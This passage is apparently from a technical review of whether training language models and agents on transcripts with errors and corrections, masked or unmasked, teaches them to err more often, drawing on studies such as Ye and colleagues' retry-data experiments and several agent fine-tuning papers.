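| 8B, before training | 19.3% | 53.1% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| 8B, error-free | 35.2% | 57.8% | 47.5% | 56.7% |
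| 8B, unmasked | 44.9% | 23.7% | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| 8B, masked | 46.6% | 18.0% | 52.2% | 61.4% |

With masking, the smaller model answered seven more tasks correctly and the larger one three more. Masking also reduced the share of turns with an error by more than 5 percentage points in both models. The masked models trained on 17% fewer tokens, so more data cannot explain their advantage.

With masking, both models used a slightly smaller share of the reference solution's tools, counting tools used at any point. The larger model also did slightly worse when the tools had to appear in the right order. These differences are about 1 point or less, but they may arise because masking a whole failed turn can remove a good choice of tool from training. For example, a turn can call the right tool but fail because of a wrong file path.

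Training on the errors without a mask did not make these models more error-prone than they were before. The larger model's share of turns with an error fell from 53.1% to 23.7%. This fits the earlier argument that training moves a model's error rate towards that of its data, since 16% of the turns in the transcripts contained errors, compared with about half of the models' turns before training.

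### Comparisons with clean data

Results differ on whether training on unmasked errors is worse than training on no errors. It was much worse in Fu and colleagues' experiment. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, unmasked transcripts with errors beat error-free ones by 4 points for the smaller model and nearly 10 for the larger. Chen and colleagues also got a higher average reward from adding 708 unmasked correction transcripts (0.665) than from adding the other half of the clean transcripts, roughly 2,800 (0.636).

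These comparisons change more than the presence of errors. Ouyang and colleagues' clean transcripts followed hand-checked solutions, so they may have been less varied than the teacher's own attempts. Chen and colleagues' corrections came from a different model than the clean transcripts. Fu and colleagues generated a new set of clean transcripts instead of editing the old ones.

The three studies also involved different kinds of errors. GPT-4o made mistakes in Fu and colleagues' games because the setup called for them, while the agents in the other two studies made theirs while trying to finish a task. A competent model might not otherwise make a staged mistake, so imitating one could do more harm. None of the three studies tests this explanation.

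### Deleting or rewriting the error instead

A developer could also delete error turns from the transcript. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) compares this with masking on SWE-bench Verified, using training sets of several sizes, and concludes that masking makes better use of the data. Deleting the turn prevents the model from imitating the error but also removes the context needed to understand the repair.

Rewriting the unwanted turns can work better than masking them. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) tests both on a 9-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's actions. The unwanted turns were those in which the teacher relied on memories that the student would not have, rather than mistakes. After one pass through the data, masking these turns raised the success rate over 800 episodes from 18.1% to 55.2%, and rewriting them raised it to 64.6%.

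Rewriting also left more turns in the loss than masking did, 40,047 compared with 27,110. After a similar number of training steps, when each model had trained on roughly the same number of turns, rewriting still led by a smaller margin, 60.2% to 55.2%. The extra turns may therefore account for about half of the final gap. The rest could arise because masking a turn leaves the model without any example of what to do in that situation.

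### How much could be chance

The effect Slinko and colleagues found for masking failed runs is about as large as the difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Such models differed by 1.1 points on average on SWE-bench Verified, even when scores were averaged over seven attempts. Two single attempts by the same model could differ by up to 4.8 points.

They therefore repeated the training for that comparison. Three unmasked models scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%, and two masked ones scored 29.8% and 29.5%. They estimate the gain from masking at 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8. But with only five trained models, the evidence is weaker than that interval suggests. If masking had no effect, both masked models would still outscore all three unmasked ones by chance one time in ten.

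Tao and colleagues report a single score for each setting, and each gap is smaller than the difference two attempts by the same model can produce. But all four gaps favour masking, which would happen by chance only one time in 16. Chen and colleagues' 10-point reversal on household tasks is about two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. A reversal of that size is not very surprising for one result among five.

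Fu and colleagues' overall difference, 128 tasks against 75, is too large for the choice of test tasks to explain, though the SciWorld result alone would be weak evidence. Their scores also vary considerably with the amount of training data and the decoding method. With four times as much training data, the masked model's success rate fell from 48.5% to 44.8% on Alfworld and from 21.7% to 16.6% on PDDL. When that model sampled at temperature 1 instead of using greedy decoding, its Alfworld success rate rose to an average of 60.1%.

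### Crashes and misjudgements

Some of the masked errors are mistakes in the format of a tool call. Tao and colleagues give the example of an agent that supplied text where a tool expected a list of two numbers. A model that stops making such mistakes will waste fewer turns, but it may be no better at finding a bug. Tao and colleagues had automatically corrected invalid line ranges while collecting the transcripts, and had removed a planning tool that kept failing, so many of the most trivial errors never reached the masking stage.

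Ouyang and colleagues' error count has a related weakness, because the same program selects the turns to mask and counts the errors in the test. It cannot detect a sensible-looking analysis of the wrong data. If masking led an agent to cause fewer crashes but make more silent mistakes, the error count would still fall. The modest rise in correct answers suggests that the improvement is at least partly real.

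A mask also helps only if it covers the errors. Fu and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human judgements of 100 turns. People agreed with 41 of the 50 "wrong" labels and 47 of the 50 "right" labels. Given how common errors were in the transcripts, this implies that the mask covered roughly three quarters of the errors. Slinko and colleagues' critic found only 28% of the harmful steps, so their small gain may understate what a more accurate mask would achieve.

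### Fewer errors or better recovery

Agents also complete more tasks when they get better at repairing their errors, so these results do not show that masking lowered the first-error rate. Error-free training raised the larger Ouyang et al. model's share of turns with an error from 53.1% to 57.8%, even though its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 35.2%.

The share of turns with an error does not settle the matter either, because it includes every repeated error after the first. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of turns that follow a good turn, and in 68% of turns that follow an error. In the long run, about 24% of its turns will contain an error, close to the unmasked larger model's figure. Two different changes would bring that down to the masked model's 18%:

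| | Errors after a good turn | Errors after an error | All turns with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 10% | 68% | 24% |
| Better recovery | 10% | 54% | 18% |
| Fewer new errors | 7% | 68% | 18% |

In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, the masked model succeeded by recovering from an early mistake that the untrained model had avoided. The task was to calculate the average surface temperature of part of a desert. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model found all four input files, but then chose the wrong tools and guessed the answer. After masked training, the model at first missed some of the files because it searched for a date written with underscores when the file names used hyphens. It then identified the problem and reached the correct answer.

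Low sampling temperatures could also hide part of the effect. Chen and colleagues tested their agents at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.1. An experiment to measure the first-error rate would need to sample at a higher temperature and count only the turns up to each agent's first mistake.

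## Can a model be pretrained on half-wrong solutions and still rarely err?

The main evidence that masking is unnecessary comes from invented mathematics problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (August 2024; shortened version at ICLR 2025), Ye, Xu and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on solutions into which a program had inserted errors and corrections. These models solved more problems than models trained on error-free solutions, and masking the errors hardly changed their accuracy, whereas Fu and colleagues found a large benefit from masking in agents. But at the highest rate of inserted errors, masking greatly changed how often Ye and colleagues' models made errors.

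### The problems and the inserted errors

The problems come from Part 2.1 of the same series, and a program generates each one along with its solution. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and the task is to calculate one of them. In one example, each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. Numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, so this sum is 7 instead of 30. Because the arithmetic is this simple, nearly all the difficulty is in working out what to calculate and in what order.

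Each step of a solution names a quantity and then calculates it. An error is naming a quantity before the solution has calculated the values it depends on. In the example, starting with Central High's film studios would be an error. Ye and colleagues chose this kind of error because it was the most common one among models trained on correct solutions, and GPT-4o made it too.

To create what they call retry data, the program inserts an error before a correct step and puts a special "back" token after it:

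*Define Central High's film studios as BACK. Define the dance studio's daypacks as p; so p = 17.*

The token marks an error, as "That is wrong." does in the multiplication transcript. Unlike Cundy and Ermon's backspace, it deletes nothing, so the wrong name stays in the context. The error ends at the name, so the solution never contains a wrong number or a step that builds on one.

The retry rate, p, is the probability that the program inserts an error before a step. After each error, the program draws again with the same probability, so several errors can come in a row. On average, p/(1 − p) errors precede each correct step. That is 0.25 errors when p is 0.2 and 1 error when p is 0.5, so at the higher rate half of the quantities that a solution names are errors.

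### Accuracy with equal amounts of training

The models had 12 layers and followed the design of GPT-2. Some trained on medium problems with up to 15 arithmetic operations and were tested on problems with up to 23. Others trained on hard problems with up to 21 operations and were tested on problems with up to 32. Both problem sets came in two versions, with the question before or after the description. Each test set had 4,096 problems, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

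Inserted errors make solutions longer. To keep the comparison fair, Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for medium problems and 52 billion for hard ones, so the models trained on errors saw fewer problems. Those models also used a learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, that had been tuned for error-free data. Both choices favour the error-free models.

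The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first averaged over all the test sets and then for medium problems that have 23 operations and begin with the question.

| Retry rate | Average, unmasked | Average, masked | 23 operations, unmasked | 23 operations, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 91.8 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
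| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | – | 90.2 | – |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

At a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78.3% to 94.5%, which removed three quarters of the wrong solutions. Masking changed the average by no more than 0.2 points at any retry rate, though it raised or lowered accuracy by a few points on some individual test sets. Each score is the best of four, from two training runs and two ways of decoding, so small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

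The masked models gained as much as the unmasked ones without being trained to write errors. So the benefit must come from learning what to write after errors in the context, and imitating the errors adds nothing.

The corrections that came with every error probably also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model on flawed reasoning with no corrections. Accuracy was 5 percentage points lower when a quarter of the examples were flawed than when none were, and it kept falling as the share of flawed examples rose.

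### How many errors the models made

Ye and colleagues counted how many times each model wrote the back token, separately for correct and wrong solutions. In a correct solution the model must have retracted every error, so the count includes all of its errors, plus any valid steps it retracted by mistake. The ranges below cover the longest problems in each of the four datasets.

| Retry rate | Retries per correct solution, unmasked | Retries per correct solution, masked |
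|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.07–0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08–0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.13–0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.59–1.02 | – |
| 0.5 | 2.32–3.70 | 0.23–0.34 |

Up to a retry rate of 0.2, the models show little sign of having learned to make errors. The error-free models got 15% to 22% of these problems wrong, so they must have made at least one error in that share of problems. The models trained at 0.2 made a similar number of retries, with or without a mask. The models trained at 0.05 made even fewer retries, but this doesn't show that they made fewer errors, because without a mask they still got 13% to 21% of the problems wrong.

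At a retry rate of 0.5, the unmasked models made two to four retries per problem, about 8 to 16 times as many as the masked ones. The unmasked models had learned to make errors on problems they could have solved without any, so the difficulty of the problems cannot explain the gap. On hard problems with 21 operations, the longest those models had trained on, both versions solved at least 99.9%, but the masked models made only one or two retries per hundred problems, while the unmasked models made about 140.

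The unmasked models made far fewer errors than their training data contained. One 21-operation solution printed in the paper has 18 steps. At that length, a model that reproduced the error frequencies in the data would average 18 errors per solution at a retry rate of 0.5 and 4.5 at 0.2. The unmasked models averaged about 1.4 and 0.02 retries, respectively, on problems of that size. The inserted errors were spread over many different quantities, so a particular wrong name was seldom the most likely continuation.

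Accuracy stayed high at an error rate of 0.5 because the models repaired nearly all their errors. On the longest problems they made about three errors per solution, but only about 6% of their solutions were wrong. If each wrong solution contained one unrepaired error and there were no false alarms, they repaired about 98% of their errors.

The claim that "masking is unnecessary" holds for accuracy at every retry rate that Ye and colleagues tested with and without masking. For the number of errors, it holds up to a retry rate of 0.2 but fails at 0.5. They acknowledge that errors rise and that masking reduces the rise, but they still write in their conclusion that the model "rarely makes mistakes" after training on data with a high error rate.

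Whether the extra errors matter depends on their consequences. Here, an error wastes a few tokens and has no further effect. The models also averaged no more than about 0.01 unnecessary calculations per problem on the longest problems. For an agent, however, each extra error could be a command that changes a file or sends a message.

### Signs of an error inside the model

Models trained only on correct solutions cannot retract a step, but their internal representations often contain evidence of an error. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these representations, to predict whether the quantity a solution had just named could be calculated yet. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities, and it flagged about 60% of the model's own errors just after the model made them.

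They compare this 60% with the 50% expected from guessing. The false alarm rate is a more useful comparison, and it is only about 1% if the 99% accuracy also holds for valid steps. The probe therefore picks up a real signal, though it misses about 40% of the model's own errors.

They then used the probe to correct the model as it wrote. Whenever the probe flagged a step, they deleted it and had the model sample another, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations and the description first, this raised accuracy only from about 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps and extends the most likely partial solutions, reached 79% when it kept 32.

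A perfect error detector would have helped more, but not enough to match retry data. With perfect detection and up to 50 attempts, accuracy on the same problems reached about 87%, while a model pretrained on data with a retry rate of 0.5 reached 94% without a detector. Resampling removes the failed attempt from the context, as Cundy and Ermon's backspace does, whereas retry data leaves it visible.

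### Adding corrections after pretraining

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained. To imitate this, Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data. They mostly used low-rank adapters, which freeze the original parameters and train small additions to some of the model's matrices. An adapter's rank determines how many new parameters it has. The table gives average accuracy at a retry rate of 0.2.

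| Training | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8 | – |
| Then an adapter of rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Then an adapter of rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Then an adapter of rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Small adapters made the models worse, and the largest hardly improved them. Masking helped at all seven ranks that Ye and colleagues tried, by more than 5 points at rank 4 and by just under 1 at rank 256. At a retry rate of 0.5, the gap at rank 4 was wider, with scores of 80.3% unmasked and 90.8% masked. An adapter too small to learn the repairs may still learn some of the errors, in which case masking prevents much of the damage.

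The adapters trained on at least half as many tokens as the original pretraining, so a shortage of data does not explain the poor results. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from solving problems correctly and requires large changes to the model. However, their adapters changed only the token embeddings and two of the attention matrices. The feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's capacity, stayed frozen. Adapters that covered those layers might have done better.

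Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, worked as well as pretraining on retry data, but it used as many tokens as the pretraining had. Models that spent the same total number of tokens on retry data from the start averaged 97.3% without a mask and 96.7% with one, so learning from clean solutions first did no lasting harm. Ye and colleagues advise developers to add corrections during pretraining, but their results show only that the whole model needs extensive training on them, at the start or later.

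Larger models may need much less training on corrections. After Tsui fine-tuned models on about 5,000 corrections, they fixed planted errors much more often, perhaps because they had already seen people correct themselves in ordinary text. But in a pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), training on verified corrections made models with 4 and 8 billion parameters better at predicting corrections without reliably making them recover from errors more often. The test had at most 25 questions per model, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so it could easily have missed an improvement.

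### Cheap, fake mistakes

A program can insert genuine errors only if it has a record of which quantities are ready to calculate, and few real datasets include that information. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a version that needs only a correct solution. The program picks a quantity from a later step, names it early, and adds the back token. Some of these insertions are valid steps, because the later quantity can already be calculated.

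At a retry rate of 0.1, fake mistakes raised average accuracy to 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% from real errors at the same rate. At a rate of 0.5, they lowered it to 74.6%, well below the error-free model. Another version, in which the fake mistake could be any quantity in the problem that the solution had not yet used, never exceeded 93.5% accuracy.

Fake mistakes also led to many more retries. On the longest problems, the models averaged about two retries per correct solution at a retry rate of 0.1 and about ten at 0.5. Masking made little difference, probably because it removes the named quantity from the loss but leaves the back token in. If the named quantity was in fact ready, the model still learns to retract a valid step.

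In *RetrySQL* (2026), Rączkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues applied nearly the same method to database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 training questions from each of the BIRD and SPIDER benchmarks. A program then created errors by inserting later steps too early, each followed by a back token. The researchers trained all the parameters of two 1.5-billion-parameter coding models on the result and compared them with models trained on the same steps without errors.

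| Model and benchmark | Error-free | Retry rate 0.2 | Retry rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder, BIRD | 54.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| OpenCoder, SPIDER | 74.3 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BIRD | 56.0 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, SPIDER | 73.3 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

Three of the four combinations gained 3 to 4 points at a retry rate of 0.2, and the fourth barely changed. So the benefit extends beyond one kind of puzzle, though it is smaller. The benefit did not keep growing with more errors. A longer version of the paper reports 57.6% for OpenCoder on BIRD at a rate of 0.5, below its peak but still above error-free training. It also says that adapters are ineffective for retry data, since the best one reached only 50.1%. But it compares them with full training on error-free data, so the shortfall could come from the adapters rather than the retry data.

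### Random errors and cautious decoding

Ye and colleagues' program chose each error at random from all the quantities that were not yet ready. Real models make errors that they can't easily distinguish from correct steps, and they tend to repeat the same ones. The probe was correct on 99% of quantities overall but caught only about 60% of the model's own errors, which suggests how much the two kinds of error differ. Training on random errors may therefore give a model most of its practice on errors it could already recognize easily.

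The corrections were also unusually clean. Each came immediately after the error, used the same token and was right. The masks covered every wrong name and nothing else. In an agent's transcript, a mistake may go unnoticed for many steps, and the critic that Slinko and colleagues used missed most of the harmful steps.

The models also generated their solutions with either greedy decoding or beam search that kept four partial solutions. Both methods favor likely outputs, so they can hide a rise in the first-error rate. With sampling at temperature 1, a model that had fully learned the frequencies in its data would make an error in half of its attempts at a retry rate of 0.5, and in a fifth of them at 0.2. The low retry counts at 0.2 therefore show that the models rarely made errors under these decoding methods, but not how much probability they had learned to assign to errors.

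## When does imitating a correction also teach the original error?

Training a model on corrections without masking the original errors makes it err more often if errors are more common in the training data than in its own output, and less often if they are rarer. Either change can go unnoticed because cautious decoding suppresses some errors and the model corrects others.

### The pull towards the data's error rate

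Take a point in a task where nothing has gone wrong yet. Let q be the share of training transcripts that contain an error there (the multiplication example called it f), and let e be the probability that the model makes one. If the next step can only be right or wrong, the average loss at that point is

L(e) = − q · log e − (1 − q) · log(1 − e)

and its slope is

dL/de = (e − q) / (e(1 − e))

The loss is lowest at e = q. When e is below q, the slope is negative, so training raises e, and when e is above q, training lowers it.

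If a model makes errors at rate e, training it on data with error rate q pushes its log-odds of an error, log(e/(1 − e)), by an amount proportional to q − e. Data with a 5% error rate therefore pushes a model that errs 1% of the time toward more errors (q − e = 0.04) and a model that errs 20% of the time toward fewer (q − e = −0.15).

The correction does not appear in this formula because its tokens come later and have their own loss terms. A better correction therefore does not weaken the direct pull at the first attempt. A mask weakens it by removing the term with q.

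The choice of transcripts can change q a great deal. Suppose a teacher model errs on 2% of its steps and always recovers, and each task takes 20 steps. About a third of its transcripts will contain an error, and the first error in those will come, on average, at about the tenth step. A developer who keeps only the transcripts with errors therefore raises q from 2% to about 10%. Adding nine error-free transcripts for each one with a correction lowers q to about 0.5%.

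A single figure for a whole dataset can also be misleading. If most errors occur on hard steps, q is high there and close to zero elsewhere, so training may raise e on some steps while lowering it on others.

### Spread and decoding

Models trained on datasets with the same q can behave very differently. Suppose q is 0.5 and each model has learned it exactly. Two next steps are correct, each with probability 0.25. In one dataset, the remaining 0.5 is split among eight errors, each with probability 0.0625. In the other, a single recurring error has the full 0.5. The table shows how often each model errs.

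| Decoding | Eight possible errors | One recurring error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 36% | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 20% | 67% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the two right steps total 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 and the eight errors total 8 × 0.0625² = 0.031, so the errors make up a fifth of the total. Lower temperatures favour the most likely step, whether it is right or wrong.

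A recurring error can be the most likely next step even when its probability is below 0.5. If eight different next steps are right, with a probability of 0.1 each, and one recurring error has a probability of 0.2, always choosing the most likely step would produce the error every time. Agents often face choices like this, since there may be many sensible places to start looking for a bug. In practice the danger is smaller, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, and the probabilities of right steps that begin with the same words add up.

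Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. If players make different mistakes in the same position, the good move can still be the most common one, and a low temperature favors it. This would not remove a mistake that most of the players share.

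### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

In terms of right answers, the earlier formula for single-step tasks becomes

final accuracy = (1 − e) + e · r · c

The values below are invented.

| | First-error rate e | Recognition rate r | Repair rate c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.910 |
| After unmasked training | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.943 |
| After masked training | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.981 |

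Unmasked training triples the number of errors and still raises final accuracy by more than 3 points. With repairs this good, the first-error rate could reach 47% before final accuracy fell below its starting value. If an experiment compared the unmasked model only with the original, the training would look like a success. Comparing it with the masked model reveals the harm from the extra errors, but the gap in final accuracy is 3.8 points, much smaller than the 20-point gap in first-error rates.

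The formula also assumes that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If it does so for a fraction *a* of its right answers, the first term becomes (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). Training that makes a model quicker to object can raise *a* as well as *r*, so a fall in final accuracy doesn't prove that *e* rose.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Repairs can't make up for permanent errors. Suppose a fifth of the errors in the table are permanent, such as deleting a file with no backup. Final accuracy is then 0.908 before training, 0.894 after unmasked training and 0.965 after masked training. Unmasked training now lowers accuracy, as it does whenever more than about 14% of errors are permanent.

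It is difficult to find the share of errors that are permanent. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, separates errors that the agent later recovered from and errors that led the run to fail. It calls the second kind unrecoverable only because no recovery was observed, and a better agent might have recovered. A mistaken message or payment may also do permanent harm even if the agent notices the mistake at once and completes the task.

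A developer can also reduce the harm errors do without making them less frequent. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) built agents that start calling tools while the user is still speaking. An agent that has heard only part of a request will sometimes guess wrong, so 10% of the training examples contained a wrong early call that the agent later changed or removed. A 32-billion-parameter model produced these wrong calls by guessing from incomplete requests.

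The system runs an early call immediately only if the tool just reads information. It holds back any call to a tool that changes something until the user has finished and the agent has stopped revising its plan. If the agent withdraws such a call before then, the call never runs.

Hooper and colleagues fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models this way and compared them with models trained to wait for the whole request. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.1% for one model and from 66.8% to 65.2% for the other, while the average delay fell from 4.1 to 2.5 seconds and from 5.0 to 2.5. Accuracy was based on the final state, so a wrong call that the agent fixed in time did not count against it. These results don't show how often the agents guessed wrong, or whether the examples with errors made them guess wrong more often.

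The agents did much worse on 177 requests that people had spoken spontaneously, with hesitations and changes of mind. One model completed 13.6% of them, compared with 22.0% for its counterpart that waited, and the other completed 15.3%, compared with 19.2% for its counterpart. They were also slower than their counterparts because they sometimes repeated actions. Holding back risky calls protects against errors that the agent withdraws, but it does not help an agent that fails to settle on the right call.

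### A possible explanation for the conflicting results

These conditions suggest the hypothesis that leaving errors in the loss, rather than masking them, does the most harm when the data contain more errors than the model would make, when the same errors recur often enough to become the most likely step, and when each error has serious consequences or is hard to repair. It should do little harm when none of these conditions holds.

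The main results fit this pattern. In the pretraining study by Ye and colleagues, a program inserted errors at random, and each took up only a few tokens. In AgentRefine, Fu and colleagues' experiment with text games, the mistakes were staged, and each took up a turn. Ouyang and colleagues' satellite agents, which improved even without a mask, trained on data with far fewer errors than they had been making.

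Another comparison holds the tasks and the teacher fixed. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes five attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at each of about 1,100 hard tasks. The longest successful attempts contained more error turns than the shortest ones, and students trained on the longest did worse. A higher q could explain this, but so could anything else that makes an attempt long, such as needless exploration.

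The explanation is still a hypothesis. It came after the results, and these studies also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training. No one has measured all the relevant quantities in any of them. For AgentRefine, it is only a guess that the staged errors were more common than those the untrained model would have made.

### Misplaced steps in database queries

Rączkowska and colleagues' database experiment can partly test the hypothesis, because the distribution of its errors is easy to calculate. Each error was a randomly chosen later step inserted too early. At a retry rate of 0.2, the right step has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones share the remaining 0.2, so the right step is always the most likely. They also decoded cautiously, using beam search with four partial solutions and a temperature of 0.5. The hypothesis predicts that under these conditions the models would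 make few extra errors and gain from the repairs, and accuracy did rise in most of their tests.

Near the end of a solution, the errors are spread over fewer possible steps. At the next-to-last step, the only possible error is to jump ahead to the last one. At a retry rate of 0.5, that error is as likely as the right step. This might be one reason the score was lower at 0.5 than at 0.2 or 0.3.

The results by difficulty are less consistent. If training raises the error rate mainly where the model was already reliable, accuracy should improve least on easy questions. Qwen2.5-Coder's results on the BIRD benchmark fit this prediction. At a retry rate of 0.3, its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 39.1% on the hardest questions and fell from 65.5% to 63.9% on the simplest. But OpenCoder improved more on the simplest questions (from 62.7% to 68.0%) than on the hardest (from 39.5% to 43.3%).

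Rączkowska and colleagues also found that the model was less confident just before a back token than just after it. Its most likely next token had a lower average probability, and repeated runs differed more. They conclude that the model is uncertain as it makes a mistake and more certain once it has corrected itself. But a model that had learned to imitate random errors would show the same pattern, because it couldn't predict which wrong step a program would pick and so would spread its probability over many tokens.

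They did not report a first-error rate or test a mask. A first error would also be hard to define for some of these examples. In one, the program counts describing the sort order before choosing the columns as an error, although the finished query would be the same either way.

### Wrong turns in a maze

*Training on Mistakes Improves Problem Solving Performance* (2024), a small experiment from a personal blog, used more contained errors. It trained two versions of a 10-million-parameter model to solve mazes between 3 and 9 tiles wide, one on perfect solutions and the other on solutions that took a wrong turn at 20% of junctions and immediately went back.

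A junction in a maze has very few wrong exits, so each can get a substantial share of the 20%, while the right exit still has 80%. On 2,000 test mazes, the model trained with wrong turns solved 2% to 5% more, and did better at every model size tested. A solution counted if it reached the end without crossing a wall, however many times it turned back.

The result fits the hypothesis, since a wrong turn adds a few moves and the repair is always the same. It also fits the simpler explanation that a model which has never seen backtracking can't recover from a wrong turn. The author accepts that the data train the model to make mistakes and argues that the benefit of backtracking outweighs this. The post illustrates the point with one junction, where both models gave the right move a probability of about 70%, but it doesn't count wrong turns overall or include a masked version. The result is weak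 evidence, though it agrees with the larger pretraining study.

### Reinforcement learning after corrupted examples

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. This could remove errors the model learned by imitation.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They identified six common kinds of error in a model's own failed solutions, then used a program to insert such errors into correct solutions and recalculate everything that followed. They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Including the error-free version, they had 361 versions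 of the training data.

None of the examples included a correction, so the experiment tests only the imitation of errors. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with error-free examples to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. The pull towards q predicts this decline for a model that has learned no repairs.

Errors that replaced a number with a random one between 1 and 1,000 did less damage than the other kinds, which included systematic errors such as multiplying instead of dividing. This supports the idea that spread matters, but calculation errors also had random sizes and did not share this advantage.

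Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy back to about 60% whatever the share of corrupted examples, with averages within 0.5 points of the result that followed error-free fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still helped, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0%. It seems to have helped mainly by teaching the format, because reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on just eight three-line sums, all of them wrong, gave 69.3%.

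Errors learned from corrections might be harder to remove. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the average reward is 1 − e(1 − rc), where e is the rate of first errors and rc is the fraction of them that the model repairs. Each first error therefore lowers the expected reward by 1 − rc. The models in Misra and colleagues' experiment had no training in repair, and an error usually lost the whole reward. With r and c both at 0.9, an error lowers the expected reward by only 0.19, so the pressure against it is about a fifth as strong. If a model repaired nearly all its errors, training would put almost no pressure on it to stop making them, unless the reward also penalized long solutions or wasted actions. Misra and colleagues did not test this, and they name self-correction as a subject for future work.

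### The few direct measurements

Direct evidence on first errors is scarce. The most informative experiment would train a model on corrections with and without a mask, sample from it at temperature 1, and count its first errors before and after training. None of the studies here does all of this. Ye and colleagues come closest with their retry counts, but they used cautious decoding.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, separated the first answer in a long piece of mathematical reasoning from the checking that follows. In eight reasoning models, over 90% of the later answers confirmed an earlier one, and all the checking added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy.

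They then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on reasoning that stopped after either the first or the sixth answer, using datasets with equal numbers of tokens. Stopping after the sixth answer raised final accuracy by 4.05 points on average, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from corrections. But those transcripts contained mainly repeated right answers, so the result shows a benefit from extra reasoning and provides little evidence about imitating errors.

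Another of their experiments is more relevant. For about 6,000 problems, they had one transcript with a wrong answer that was later corrected and another with only right answers. They trained on five mixtures of the two kinds. The repair rate in this table is the chance that a right answer follows a wrong one.

| Share of transcripts with a corrected answer | Llama, final accuracy | Llama, repair rate | Qwen, final accuracy | Qwen, repair rate |
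|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

The mixture made no clear difference. The models rarely repaired a wrong answer, so their final accuracy must have been close to their first-answer accuracy, and a large rise in wrong first answers would have lowered it. Every training transcript in the last row contained a wrong answer, so if q applied to whole answers, those models should have become much worse at their first attempt.

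Applying q to single steps makes more sense. A transcript can run to thousands of tokens and reach a wrong answer through one slip. If slips are independent, a model that gets 27% of its first answers right makes about 1.3 slips per solution on average, and one that gets 44% right makes about 0.8. Training on data with roughly one slip per transcript would then change either model's error rate very little.

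That explains why the corrected transcripts did not do more harm, but not why the others did no better. The mistakes probably differed from problem to problem, so no particular mistake became likely. Transcripts with only correct answers may also have contained mistakes in their intermediate steps, which would make the two kinds of data more alike than they seem.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report first-attempt accuracy before and after fine-tuning on corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, then asked it to look for a mistake and try again. One fine-tuning dataset kept only cases where the second attempt corrected a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with right ones the model had given separately. In the table, "spoiled" means the second attempt replaced a right answer with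 a wrong one. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

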